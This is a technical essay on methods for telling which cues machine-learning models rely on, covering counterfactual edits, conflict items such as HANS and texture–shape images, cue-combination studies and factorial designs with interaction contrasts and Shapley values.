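*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this procedure. A language model proposes features and writes a short piece of code to detect each one. The researchers keep the features that are associated with a particular label in the data. They then prompt a language model to make a small edit to a text that removes the feature but preserves the correct label. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks the label. Finally, they compare the classifier's predictions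 before and after the edit.

They call a feature causally exploited if removing it meets three criteria:

- The classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average.
- The fall is statistically significant at the 1% level in a test on the paired texts.
- The change is in the expected direction, so that removing a sign of contradiction makes the classifier less inclined to predict contradiction.

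The third criterion adds little, since a fall of 3 points is already in the expected direction.

Of ten features that predicted the label in the data, nine met the criteria for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The strongest predictor, a word like "always" in the first sentence together with a word like "never" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten but failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as an example of a correlation that the models do not exploit, but the feature may well have an effect that the test was too small to establish. The average fall was 7.4 points, about the same as for some features that passed, but only 27 pairs of texts were available. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass.

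The rewrites can also change the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 edits to inference questions and found that the correct label had changed in five. Even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall on those five, perhaps from nearly 100% to nearly zero. That alone could produce an average fall of up to 10 points, while the falls for the nine features that passed on BERT were between 7 and 15 points. The actual error is probably smaller, because the five were borderline cases such as "never" becoming "rarely". RoBERTa also showed almost no change on the same edited texts for three features that had a clear effect on BERT, which would be surprising if the edits had altered the right answer.

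The researchers also tested film reviews, where words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the label well. None of the 13 features they could test met the criteria, and removing them changed the probabilities by less than 1 point on average. The classifier may still rely on the word "terrible", because the rewrite had to leave the review negative. Other negative wording therefore remained, and removing one cue can have no effect when others duplicate it.

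### Edits that change several features

One of the texts in *UNMASK* says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second sentence denies it. To remove the contrast between "all" and "no one", the rewrite dropped "all" twice and replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". This one edit removed four of the ten features. If the classifier's probability fell, the edit would be the cause, but the comparison would not show how much each of the four features contributed.

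Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what any one feature contributes. That is right if all the changes push the prediction the same way, but if two changes partly cancel each other, one feature may contribute more than the measured effect. They also ran a stricter test on online comments labelled as toxic or not, removing one feature and keeping the others. Interjections had passed when several features were removed together, but they failed this test for BERT.

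Adding a cue can change several features too. To test whether a model treats Black and White users differently, researchers often signal the user's race with a first name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with explicit statements, African American dialect, and records of earlier conversations. They gave three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, where the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender.

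In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the answers favoured Black users with at least one signal of race and White users with another, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender signals also produced opposite results in eight of the nine combinations. Changing the signal while keeping the group altered the pattern of answers more than changing the group while keeping the signal.

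One reason is that the signals carry other information. Earlier conversations make the prompt longer, change its topics and raise its reading level, while the dialect lowers its reading level. A name can suggest social class as well as race. When the researchers asked OLMo2-7B to guess the user's race, it never identified the user as Black from the dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. OLMo2-7B was apparently responding to the wording rather than to an inference about race, although a model's guess about the user is imperfect evidence of what influences its advice.

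Tonneau and colleagues still measured causal effects. Two prompts that differ only in dialect are a minimal pair, so a consistent difference between the answers is an effect of dialect. It would be a mistake to call it an effect of race. To make a claim about race, a researcher needs several signals that have little in common except the group they point to, and needs to check what else each signal changes.

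### Rewriting twice

If rewriting a text always has the same side effects, researchers can remove them from the comparison. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which give a text a score that developers use to train language models. They told GPT-4o to change one attribute of each text and nothing else, but it also corrected spelling mistakes.

Their solution is to rewrite the text again so that the attribute returns, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose an attribute adds f to the score. The original text has the attribute and scores f + u, where u covers everything else about it, including its spelling. The first rewrite lacks the attribute and scores e₁, and the second has it again and scores f + e₂. Then

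original − first rewrite = f + u − e₁

second rewrite − first rewrite = f + e₂ − e₁.

If the two rewrites have the same side effects on average, e₁ and e₂ cancel and only f remains.

One test of the method estimated the effect of beginning a film review with a vowel, which should not affect the score. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite made it begin with a consonant but also removed the errors, and it scored −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from a single rewrite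 became increasingly negative.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. Correcting spelling meets the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions. A change in reading level would not meet it in a test of dialect, because rewriting into the dialect lowers the reading level and rewriting back raises it. Double rewriting would therefore count the difference in reading level, like any other feature that changes with the attribute, as part of the effect.

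Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short texts had suggested. Much of the apparent preference for length may have come from other differences between those texts. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a perfect rewrite to check against, so someone still has to read the rewrites and judge whether they are good enough.

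### Effects that depend on the rest of the prompt

An experiment that changes one cue measures its effect with the other cues in a particular state. Suppose p(A, B) is the probability of an answer, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Changing A while B is absent measures p(1, 0) − p(0, 0). The effect of A when B is present is p(1, 1) − p(0, 1), which can be smaller, larger or in the opposite direction. For example, adding an expert's opinion might raise the probability of choosing an option from 20% to 60% when the question has no other cues, but only from 90% to 92% when the prompt also quotes a textbook that supports that option.

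The position of a cue is also a background condition that can affect the result. Gupta and colleagues trained their models with the cue placed before the question. One method, which trains the model's internal activations to stay the same with and without the cue, reduced Llama's following of wrong cues by 82% when the cue came before the answer options, but by only 17% when it came after them. The original model had followed the cues used in this comparison about equally often in both positions, so the difference was not due to later cues being stronger. Testing only the position used in training would have greatly overstated the effect of the training.

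Adding a cue and removing one can also give different results, because they start from different texts. A harsh word may affect the model's output much more in a neutral review than in one already full of harsh words. Reber and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for texts that originally had an attribute and texts that did not, and found that the two estimates can differ considerably.

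Some cues, such as the fame of a real river, do not allow a minimal pair, because replacing the river also changes its length. A researcher could invent a river and call it world-famous in one prompt and little known in the other, but this minimal pair would only test the effect of a statement about fame. A model learns of the Nile's fame from the many texts it was trained on, and it might follow the statement without favouring the more famous of two real rivers. Changing the training texts would come closer to testing real fame, for instance by adding many passages that mention a river without hinting at its size. However, this requires retraining a model for each test, and passages about a river's trade or wildlife could still lead the model to infer that it is long.

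## Tests in which the cues disagree

When researchers cannot change a cue such as fame, they can look for conflict items, which are questions where that cue favours one answer and another cue favours a different one. In "The Irtysh or the Thames?", for example, fame favours the Thames and being named first favours the Irtysh. Unlike a minimal pair, a conflict test needs only one prompt, and it records which cue the answer follows. When two cues almost always agree in natural questions, researchers have to construct conflict items.

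### Sentences made of the same words

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could work this out from the grammar, or it could assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. These two methods give different answers for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply "The actor paid the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS, built from cases like this.

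HANS covers three rules that a model might have learned, each a special case of the one before it:

- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence implies any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies any complete phrase or clause within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept".

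The rules worked well in MNLI, the inference dataset the researchers used to train their four models. Lexical overlap gave the right answer in 2,158 (89%) of the 2,419 training examples it applied to. About half of the exceptions had "not" or a similar word in only the first sentence, so a model could handle them with another simple rule.

For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each. BERT, the strongest model, was right on 84% of ordinary MNLI questions, but its results on HANS were very uneven:

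| Rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored between 1% and 11% on items where the rules gave the wrong answer. These items were not harder for people. Crowd workers answered 77% of them and 75% of the others correctly, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

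Because the rules are nested, an error on a constituent item could come from any of the three. The lexical overlap items exclude the two narrower rules, so errors on them suggest that the model used the broadest rule. But BERT did not apply that rule uniformly. Its accuracy was 39% when the misleading sentence rearranged a pair joined by "and", but 0% when the sentence swapped subject and object.

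HANS also never varies the overlap itself, since every second sentence uses only words from the first. A model that output "yes" for any pair of short, simple sentences would get similar scores. In earlier work, Naik and colleagues varied the overlap by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. They also found evidence that models use overlap.

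### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, applied the same idea to pictures. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these conflict images, in 16 categories, from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four neural networks they tested had classified every original picture correctly.

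Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Of the networks, all trained on photographs from ImageNet, ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time and the others between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's design did not force it to prefer texture.

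### What the winning cue shows

A conflict test ranks two cues against each other, but it does not measure how much a model uses either. Suppose that a model chooses between two options, and that shape and texture each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of the option they favour. In a conflict, only the difference between the two amounts matters. Here are two invented models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
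|---|---|---|
| Log-odds added by shape | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds added by texture | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Follows texture in a conflict | 73% | 73% |
| Right with shape alone | 88% | 52% |
| Right with texture alone | 95% | 75% |
| Right when both agree | 99% | 77% |

The conflict test cannot distinguish these models, although the first recognises shapes well and the second hardly at all. A third model might use shape only when an image has no recognisable texture. It would classify every conflict image by texture, yet still identify every object when only its shape is shown.

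Reporting only the share of shape answers hides a similar difference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that names them on 80% and 20%. On the images that Geirhos and colleagues made, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks (the type in the original study) named the shape on an average of 4% and the texture on 21% when they could use any of their usual labels. When they had to choose from a short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the share of shape answers is 16% with the usual labels and 40% with the short list, and in both cases at least half of the answers matched neither cue.

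The ranking also depends on how strongly the test presents each cue. Kim and colleagues found some images in which one cue was barely visible, such as a keyboard obscured by elephant skin. When they asked people to name the shapes and textures, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strong human preference for shape may therefore arise partly because people could not recognise some of the blended textures.

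### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that a network can follow the more conspicuous cue when cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary images. They measured dependence by weakening one feature at a time and recording how much accuracy remained.

They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and its local shapes by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. For texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and for colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

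| Weakened feature | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mostly on local shape. This contradicts the earlier study's main conclusion, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Some of the earlier study's texture pictures showed many copies of an object, such as a wall of bottles, so they also contained local shapes. Both results are compatible with a network that recognises small parts of an object better than its outline.

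The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less secure, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network regardless of the lost shape. The experiment does show that ResNet-50 can still recognise most objects after much of an image's fine texture is removed, which one would not have guessed from the conflict test.

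Kim and colleagues prefer to test each cue in images designed to isolate it. On their images, convolutional networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. However, the shapes came from classes such as clocks and the textures from classes such as strawberries, so the choice of classes may explain part of the difference.

### Training data that cannot decide

Conflict tests can also show what a model learns when two cues agree on every training example. If all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can separate the two equally well by language or by the presence of code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which cue it learned.

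In 2026, one researcher ran this experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using 37 features of a text, including its language, its tone, whether it contained code and whether it made false claims. These gave 663 usable pairs of features. The researcher trained the model on each pair twice, once with the correlation running in each direction, for a total of 1,326 contests.

The researcher scored each contest by the log-odds that the classifier gave to the label matching one feature over the label matching the other, averaged over the two missing combinations. Averaging cancels any general preference for one label. For example, a preference for the Spanish-code label raises the score for language on Spanish prose and lowers it by the same amount on English code.

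A single strength for each feature, much like a chess rating, predicted most results:

score of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Using strengths estimated from the other pairs, the researcher correctly predicted the winner of a left-out pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, and 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's internal activity. Language was among the strongest features and lying among the weakest. For example, a classifier trained on emotional falsehoods and unemotional truths grouped an unemotional passage with the truths at odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false.

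Sometimes reversing the correlation between two features changed which one the model learned. When the training data contrasted confident, happy passages with hesitant, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned mood. When the data contrasted confident, sad passages with hesitant, happy ones, it learned confidence. If each feature had a fixed strength, the model would have learned the stronger one in both cases. These changes were rare and occurred almost only in fine-tuning, and the researcher could not establish what caused them. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label.

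The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the study's conclusions was wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture was right at around 80%. The main worry was that language models had written the passages. An AI system had also done most of the work, and nobody had reviewed its code in detail. The contests also measure what a classifier learns from new training data, not which cue an existing model uses to answer an ordinary question.

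### From a perfect correlation to none

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how often the cues agreed. They laid a pattern over photographs of ten kinds of object, with one pattern for each kind, and changed how often the pattern matched the object in training. They then trained simple classifiers on the fixed outputs of existing image models and tested them in several ways:

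| Pattern matches object in training | Accuracy when they match | Accuracy in conflict | Chooses the pattern in conflict | Accuracy with pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

A test in which the pattern and object always matched would misrank these classifiers on object recognition. The last column also confirms that a classifier can use a cue on its own even if it follows a different cue when the two conflict. The classifiers trained on a perfect correlation identified the object in 11.4% of the conflict images, about chance, but in 35.6% when the researchers removed the pattern.

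A fourth test kept the pattern but removed almost all of the object. The same classifiers chose the pattern's class 83.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for classifiers trained on images in which the pattern matched the class only at chance.

The benefit of a weak correlation did not last. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, and those first trained on data in which the pattern was no more predictive than chance classified 30.5% of conflict images correctly. After one pass through new training data in which the pattern was highly predictive, their accuracy on these images fell to 4.7%.

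A model that follows one cue over another cannot always use the second cue when it appears alone. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained small language models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In 99% of the training examples, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. On ordinary reviews without this cue, Llama 3.2 1B was right only 49.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% after training without it. The model had apparently stopped using the words of the review, even when the capitalization cue was absent. When the training cue was instead a speaker's label at the start of the review, Gemma 3 1B still classified 84.2% of ordinary reviews correctly.

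Singh also trained Llama on data in which word overlap gave the right answer 99% of the time. The model then scored 95.8% on aligned items and 81.1% on a balanced set. If half of the balanced set was aligned and that half was as easy as the other aligned items, Llama got about 66% of the misaligned half right. That is far better than BERT did on HANS, but the two tests measure overlap differently, so the scores are not directly comparable.

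### Instructions that a robot does not need

A cue can be redundant in training without anyone planning it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, studied two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one group of tasks, the same scene allowed ten tasks, so the robot needed the instruction. In another, the arrangement of the objects always revealed the task, making the instruction redundant. The researchers replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

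The first model, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in settings where it had needed instructions during training, and at most 1% of the time in settings where it had not. In the latter settings, it also succeeded on at least 97% of trials when the instruction was gibberish. The conflict test and the removal test therefore both show that the model did not use the instruction in those settings.

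The second model, π0.5, followed the new instruction on 28% of trials in that group, did the scene's usual task on 30%, and completed neither on 42%. A score based only on the first two figures would leave out the most common outcome and make the instruction and the scene look about equally influential. With unreadable instructions, the model's success rate fell to between 62% and 72%, so it used the instruction to some extent.

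A model may not learn a cue even if that cue always points to the right answer in training. Xie and Alanwar retrained OpenVLA on the tasks that required instructions and added a coloured square to every image, with a different colour for each task. When the image showed one task's square but the instruction was for another task, the model followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already follow instructions, so it had little to gain from learning the colours.

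### Comparing the weights with an ideal observer

When two cues give slightly different estimates of a quantity, a careful observer combines them and gives more weight to the more reliable one. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best weight for an image combined with a text is

w(image) = (1/σ²image) / (1/σ²image + 1/σ²text),

where σ is the typical size of each cue's error. Suppose that an image puts a marker at 0.50 on a line, with an error of 0.03, and a text puts it at 0.60, with an error of 0.06. The image gets a weight of 0.8, so the best estimate is 0.52. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) compares models' answers with this formula, with equal weights, and with weights fitted to the answers.

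Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models a task of this kind. They used six levels of blur for the marker and six levels of precision for the text, from an exact position to a wide interval. They first measured each model's errors with one cue at a time, then set the two cues 0.05 or 0.10 apart and estimated the weight the model gave to the image.

In all six models, this weight rose with the ideal weight, but by less than it should have. For each increase of 0.10 in the ideal weight, it rose by 0.011 to 0.082, depending on the model. The ideal weight here is calculated as if every position within the stated interval were equally likely, which is what the text implies. If the errors are assumed to be normally distributed instead, the range is 0.023 to 0.099, and two of the models are almost ideal.

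An average weight can also obscure how a model reaches its answers. If the marker is at 0.50 in the image and 0.60 in the text, a weight of 0.3 on the image could mean that the model usually answers 0.57, or that it answers 0.60 on 70% of trials and 0.50 on the rest. The two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the individual answers. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the interval in the text.

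For a choice between two answers, *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses log-odds. Its simplest observer treats the text and the image as independent evidence and adds them:

log-odds with both = log-odds with text + log-odds with image − prior log-odds.

The prior is what the observer would believe without either cue. It appears in both single-cue terms, so the formula subtracts it once. With an even prior, text that favours "cat" by 4 to 1 and an image that favours "dog" by 9 to 1 together favour "dog" by 9 to 4. If a model's answers differ from the formula's prediction when the cues conflict, at least one cue has more or less influence in combination than alone, or the cues are not independent.

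### Are conflict items too unnatural?

Brunswik's objection to separating cues that normally occur together applies to all these experiments. A network trained on photographs has never seen a cat with elephant skin, and what it does with one may reveal little about how it recognises ordinary cats. Geirhos and colleagues chose repainted images over silhouettes and line drawings because of a similar problem. Networks did badly on drawings, but they had never seen drawings in training, so the missing texture may not have been the reason. Kim and colleagues found many unrecognisable images, which suggests that repainting only partly solved the problem.

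A better defence is to check that the items are fair in other respects. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions they needed, and avoided sentences that a model could reject on plausibility alone. They also showed that BERT could learn to answer the items, since it scored 100% in all six groups after training with 30,000 similar examples. But it did not always learn the grammar. When its extra training included misleading passives but no valid ones, it got every valid passive wrong.

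Another objection is that an image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so a network that calls it an elephant has not made a mistake. The test still measures a preference, but the objection weakens any claim that the preference is a fault. This problem does not arise in HANS, where grammar determines the right answer, or in the robot tasks, where the instruction does.

An obvious contradiction might also change how a model treats the cues. People, for example, may stop combining sight and hearing when they infer that the two come from different sources. Small disagreements reduce this risk, so Xie and Alanwar kept theirs to a tenth of the line or less. Even so, the marker in the image lay outside the interval stated in the text on 39% of their conflict trials.

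Varying the strength of the cues shows how much a result depends on one artificial setting. Park and colleagues repeated their test with fainter and stronger patterns. After training on a perfect correlation, the classifiers labeled 60% of conflict images according to the pattern when it was faint and 90% when it was strong. The effect of the training correlation was robust, since at every strength these classifiers followed the pattern more often than those trained on weaker correlations. But the size of the preference depended partly on how strong the experimenters made the pattern.

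Researchers can avoid artificial items by collecting natural conflicts, such as the 261 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule, but these may be too few or too unusual to represent the rest. How much unnaturalness matters also depends on the test's purpose. Conflict items are a poor measure of a model's accuracy on everyday questions, where the cues mostly agree, but they are more relevant when someone trying to mislead the model controls one of the cues.

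## How to tell additive from redundant cues

A conflict item shows which of two cues a model follows when they disagree, but overlapping cues usually agree. Suppose a prompt reports one expert's opinion and then a second expert's matching opinion. The second opinion might make the model more likely to give that answer, or it might make no difference. An experimenter can find out with the simplest factorial design, which tests the model with each cue alone, both together, and neither.

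### Four conditions and one contrast

In an invented experiment, a model has to say which of two obscure rivers is longer. For each question, the experimenter picks one river at random. The prompt then reports that a geographer chose that river (cue A), that a surveyor chose it (cue B), both, or neither. The experimenter asks every question in all four conditions and records how often the model chooses the picked river. Without any cue, the rate is 50%, because the pick is random. With either cue alone, it is 80%.

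The interaction contrast combines the four rates:

p(both) − p(A) − p(B) + p(neither).

This equals [p(both) − p(B)] − [p(A) − p(neither)], the effect of the geographer's opinion when the surveyor's is present minus its effect when the surveyor's is absent. If the contrast is zero, the two effects are additive. If it is negative, the cues' combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is positive, the combined effect is larger.

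| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast in points | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive in log-odds | 50% | 80% | 80% | 94.1% | −15.9 | 0 |
| Redundant | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | −30 | −1.39 |
| Mutually reinforcing | 50% | 80% | 80% | 98% | −12 | +1.12 |
| A dominates | 50% | 80% | 65% | 80% | −15 | −0.62 |

In the additive case, each cue multiplies the odds by four. In the redundant case, once one cue is present, adding the other does not change the odds. Reinforcing cues raise the odds by more than their separate effects combined, in this example to 49 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

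When the geographer dominates, the surveyor has some influence alone but none once the geographer has given an opinion. If the two experts were equally influential alone, dominance and redundancy would both give 80% when the experts agree. An item on which the experts disagree could distinguish dominance from redundancy. A model dominated by the geographer would still follow the geographer about 80% of the time, while a model that treated the experts as interchangeable would side with each equally often.

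### Ceilings and scales

If the effects added in raw probability, two experts would give 50% + 30 + 30 = 110%, which is impossible. Even if the model always follows two experts, the contrast cannot exceed −10 percentage points at these single-cue rates. Someone who looked only at percentage points would conclude that the cues are partly redundant in every row of the table, including the one where they reinforce each other.

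Log-odds are a natural scale for a language model, because it computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When two options are each a single token, the difference between their scores is the log-odds of one over the other. Cues that each add a fixed amount to this difference are additive in log-odds.

A model may not work this way, and other reasonable assumptions give slightly different predictions. Suppose that each cue independently has a 60% chance of settling the answer, and that the model guesses when no cue does. One cue then gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, and two give 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 92%. If each cue instead shifts a normally distributed internal score by a fixed amount, a common assumption in research on perception, two cues that each give 80% alone give 95.4% together. A result of 92% would therefore be less than additive under the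 second assumption, even though it is exactly what independent cues should produce under the first.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes this problem in memory research. In a hypothetical experiment, recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, which seems to show faster forgetting. But recall is an indirect measure of what remains in memory. Loftus drew four curves that translate the quality of the stored information into the probability of recall. Two preserve the difference in forgetting, one removes it, and one reverses it. If nobody knows the right curve, the experiment can show which condition has better memory, but not which has faster forgetting.

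*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up by 10 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes for someone driving at 40, but only about 14 minutes for someone driving at 60, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time. The researchers also examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four that would clearly survive any change of scale.

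Redundancy fares better than most patterns. Let f be any scale that rises with probability. The contrast for redundant cues on that scale is

f(80%) − f(80%) − f(80%) + f(50%) = f(50%) − f(80%),

which is always negative. For the additive row it is f(94.1%) − 2f(80%) + f(50%), and its sign depends on f. So a rate of 80% with both cues rules out additivity on every scale, while a rate of 92% or 94% does not.

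This argument works only if the rates are exactly equal. If the true rate with both cues were 81%, a scale that greatly stretched the range between 80% and 81% could make the effects additive, though such a scale would be hard to justify. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call such interactions "borderline nonremovable". They also warn that a non-significant difference does not show that the rates are equal. With 100 independent questions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two rates of 80% is about ±11 points, so the second expert might still add 10 points. With 1,000 questions, the interval is about ±3.5 points.

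High baselines make the patterns even harder to distinguish. Suppose the model would choose the named river 95% of the time without any cue, and each expert again multiplies the odds by four. One expert gives 98.7%, and two give 99.7% if the effects are additive in log-odds or 98.7% if they are redundant. These predictions differ by 1 point, compared with 14 at a baseline of 50%. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the experimenter would need about 680 independent questions in each condition, instead of about 43. Questions that are difficult for the model are therefore better for this test, as are cues that favour a wrong answer.

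A ceiling can also be lower than 100%. Suppose a model guesses between two answers on 40% of the questions, whatever the prompt contains, and always follows an expert on the rest. With one expert, it picks the expert's answer 80% of the time, and no further cue can raise that rate. Adding a much stronger cue would show whether the rate could rise above 80%.

Averaging over unlike questions can shrink an effect in log-odds, and it can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose the model's rate without a cue is 20% on half of the questions and 80% on the other half, and each expert multiplies the odds by four. The average rates are then 50% with no expert, 72.1% with one and 89.2% with two. Adding the effects in log-odds, based on the first two averages, would give only 86.9% for two experts, so the cues seem to reinforce each other even though they are additive on every question. An experimenter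 who can see the model's probabilities for the options can avoid this by calculating the contrast for each question before averaging.

### Removing one cue at a time

Many studies start from a complete prompt and remove one feature at a time. In the redundant case, removing either the geographer's or the surveyor's opinion alone leaves the rate at 80%, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. Testing only single removals would therefore wrongly suggest that the model uses neither opinion. The same thing may have happened with the film reviews that Ravuru and Srivastava edited.

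Adding one cue at a time to an empty prompt can instead overstate the cues' joint effect. Each expert alone adds 30 points, which suggests that both together would add 60. Even when the cues are additive in log-odds, they add only 44.1 points together, and removing one expert from the complete prompt subtracts 14.1.

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about events with two sufficient causes. Under the "but-for" test, a cause is something without which the event would not have happened. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, discuss two fires that merge and destroy a house, where either fire would have been enough. Removing only one fire would not have saved the house, so by this test neither was a cause. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended an analysis of this general kind for decades, acknowledged in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that its simplest version fails in cases of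 redundant causation. He had earlier dismissed cases like the merging fires as useless for testing theories, because people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone regards each fire as a cause.

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a different test, building on earlier work by Hart, Honoré and Mackie. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes a cause under this test as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The first fire, the fuel, the oxygen and the lack of rain are together sufficient to destroy the house, but the other three would not be sufficient without the first fire. The second fire passes the test in the same way.

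Wright's test is for events that either happen or don't, but we can apply it to the experts by treating the rise to 80% as the effect. The question with the geographer's opinion is sufficient for that rise without the surveyor's, but the question alone is not. Applying the test to each cue therefore means comparing a prompt that contains only that cue with one that contains no cues, as well as removing the cue from the complete prompt.

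German lawyers have a shortcut for such cases, the "formula of alternatives". It counts each of several conditions as a cause if the effect would survive removing any one of them but not removing all of them. Wright and Puppe object that irrelevant conditions can pass this test. Suppose an experimenter removes both experts' opinions and a sentence about the weather, and the rate falls to 50%. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, so the formula would count the weather as a cause. Removing a group of cues shows that something in the group matters, but the experimenter has to test the cues separately to find out which ones do.

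Even a factorial experiment cannot distinguish two ways a model might treat cues as redundant. The model might reach an answer after processing the geographer's opinion and make no use of the surveyor's, or it might combine the two and treat them as one opinion. In both cases, the results would be 50% with neither opinion and 80% with either or both. The first case is like a fire that destroys a house before a second fire arrives. Only the first fire is a cause, although the second would have been enough. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from inside the model, where removing a component may not reveal its role if another can take over.

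### Why one score per cue is not enough

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, are a popular way to divide an effect among several causes. They average the contribution of each cue over every order in which one could add the cues. With two cues, A comes first in one order and second in the other, so its value is

½ × [p(A) − p(neither)] + ½ × [p(both) − p(B)].

For redundant experts this is ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 points each. For experts whose effects are additive in log-odds it is ½ × 30 + ½ × 14.1, or about 22 points each. The values always add up to the joint effect, which is 30 points for the redundant experts and 44.1 for the additive ones. Removing the cues in every possible order gives the same results as adding them.

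A Shapley value avoids the mistake of giving redundant cues no credit, but very different patterns can produce the same value:

| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of each cue | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15 | −30 |
| Additive in probability | 50% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| Effective only together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 15 | +30 |

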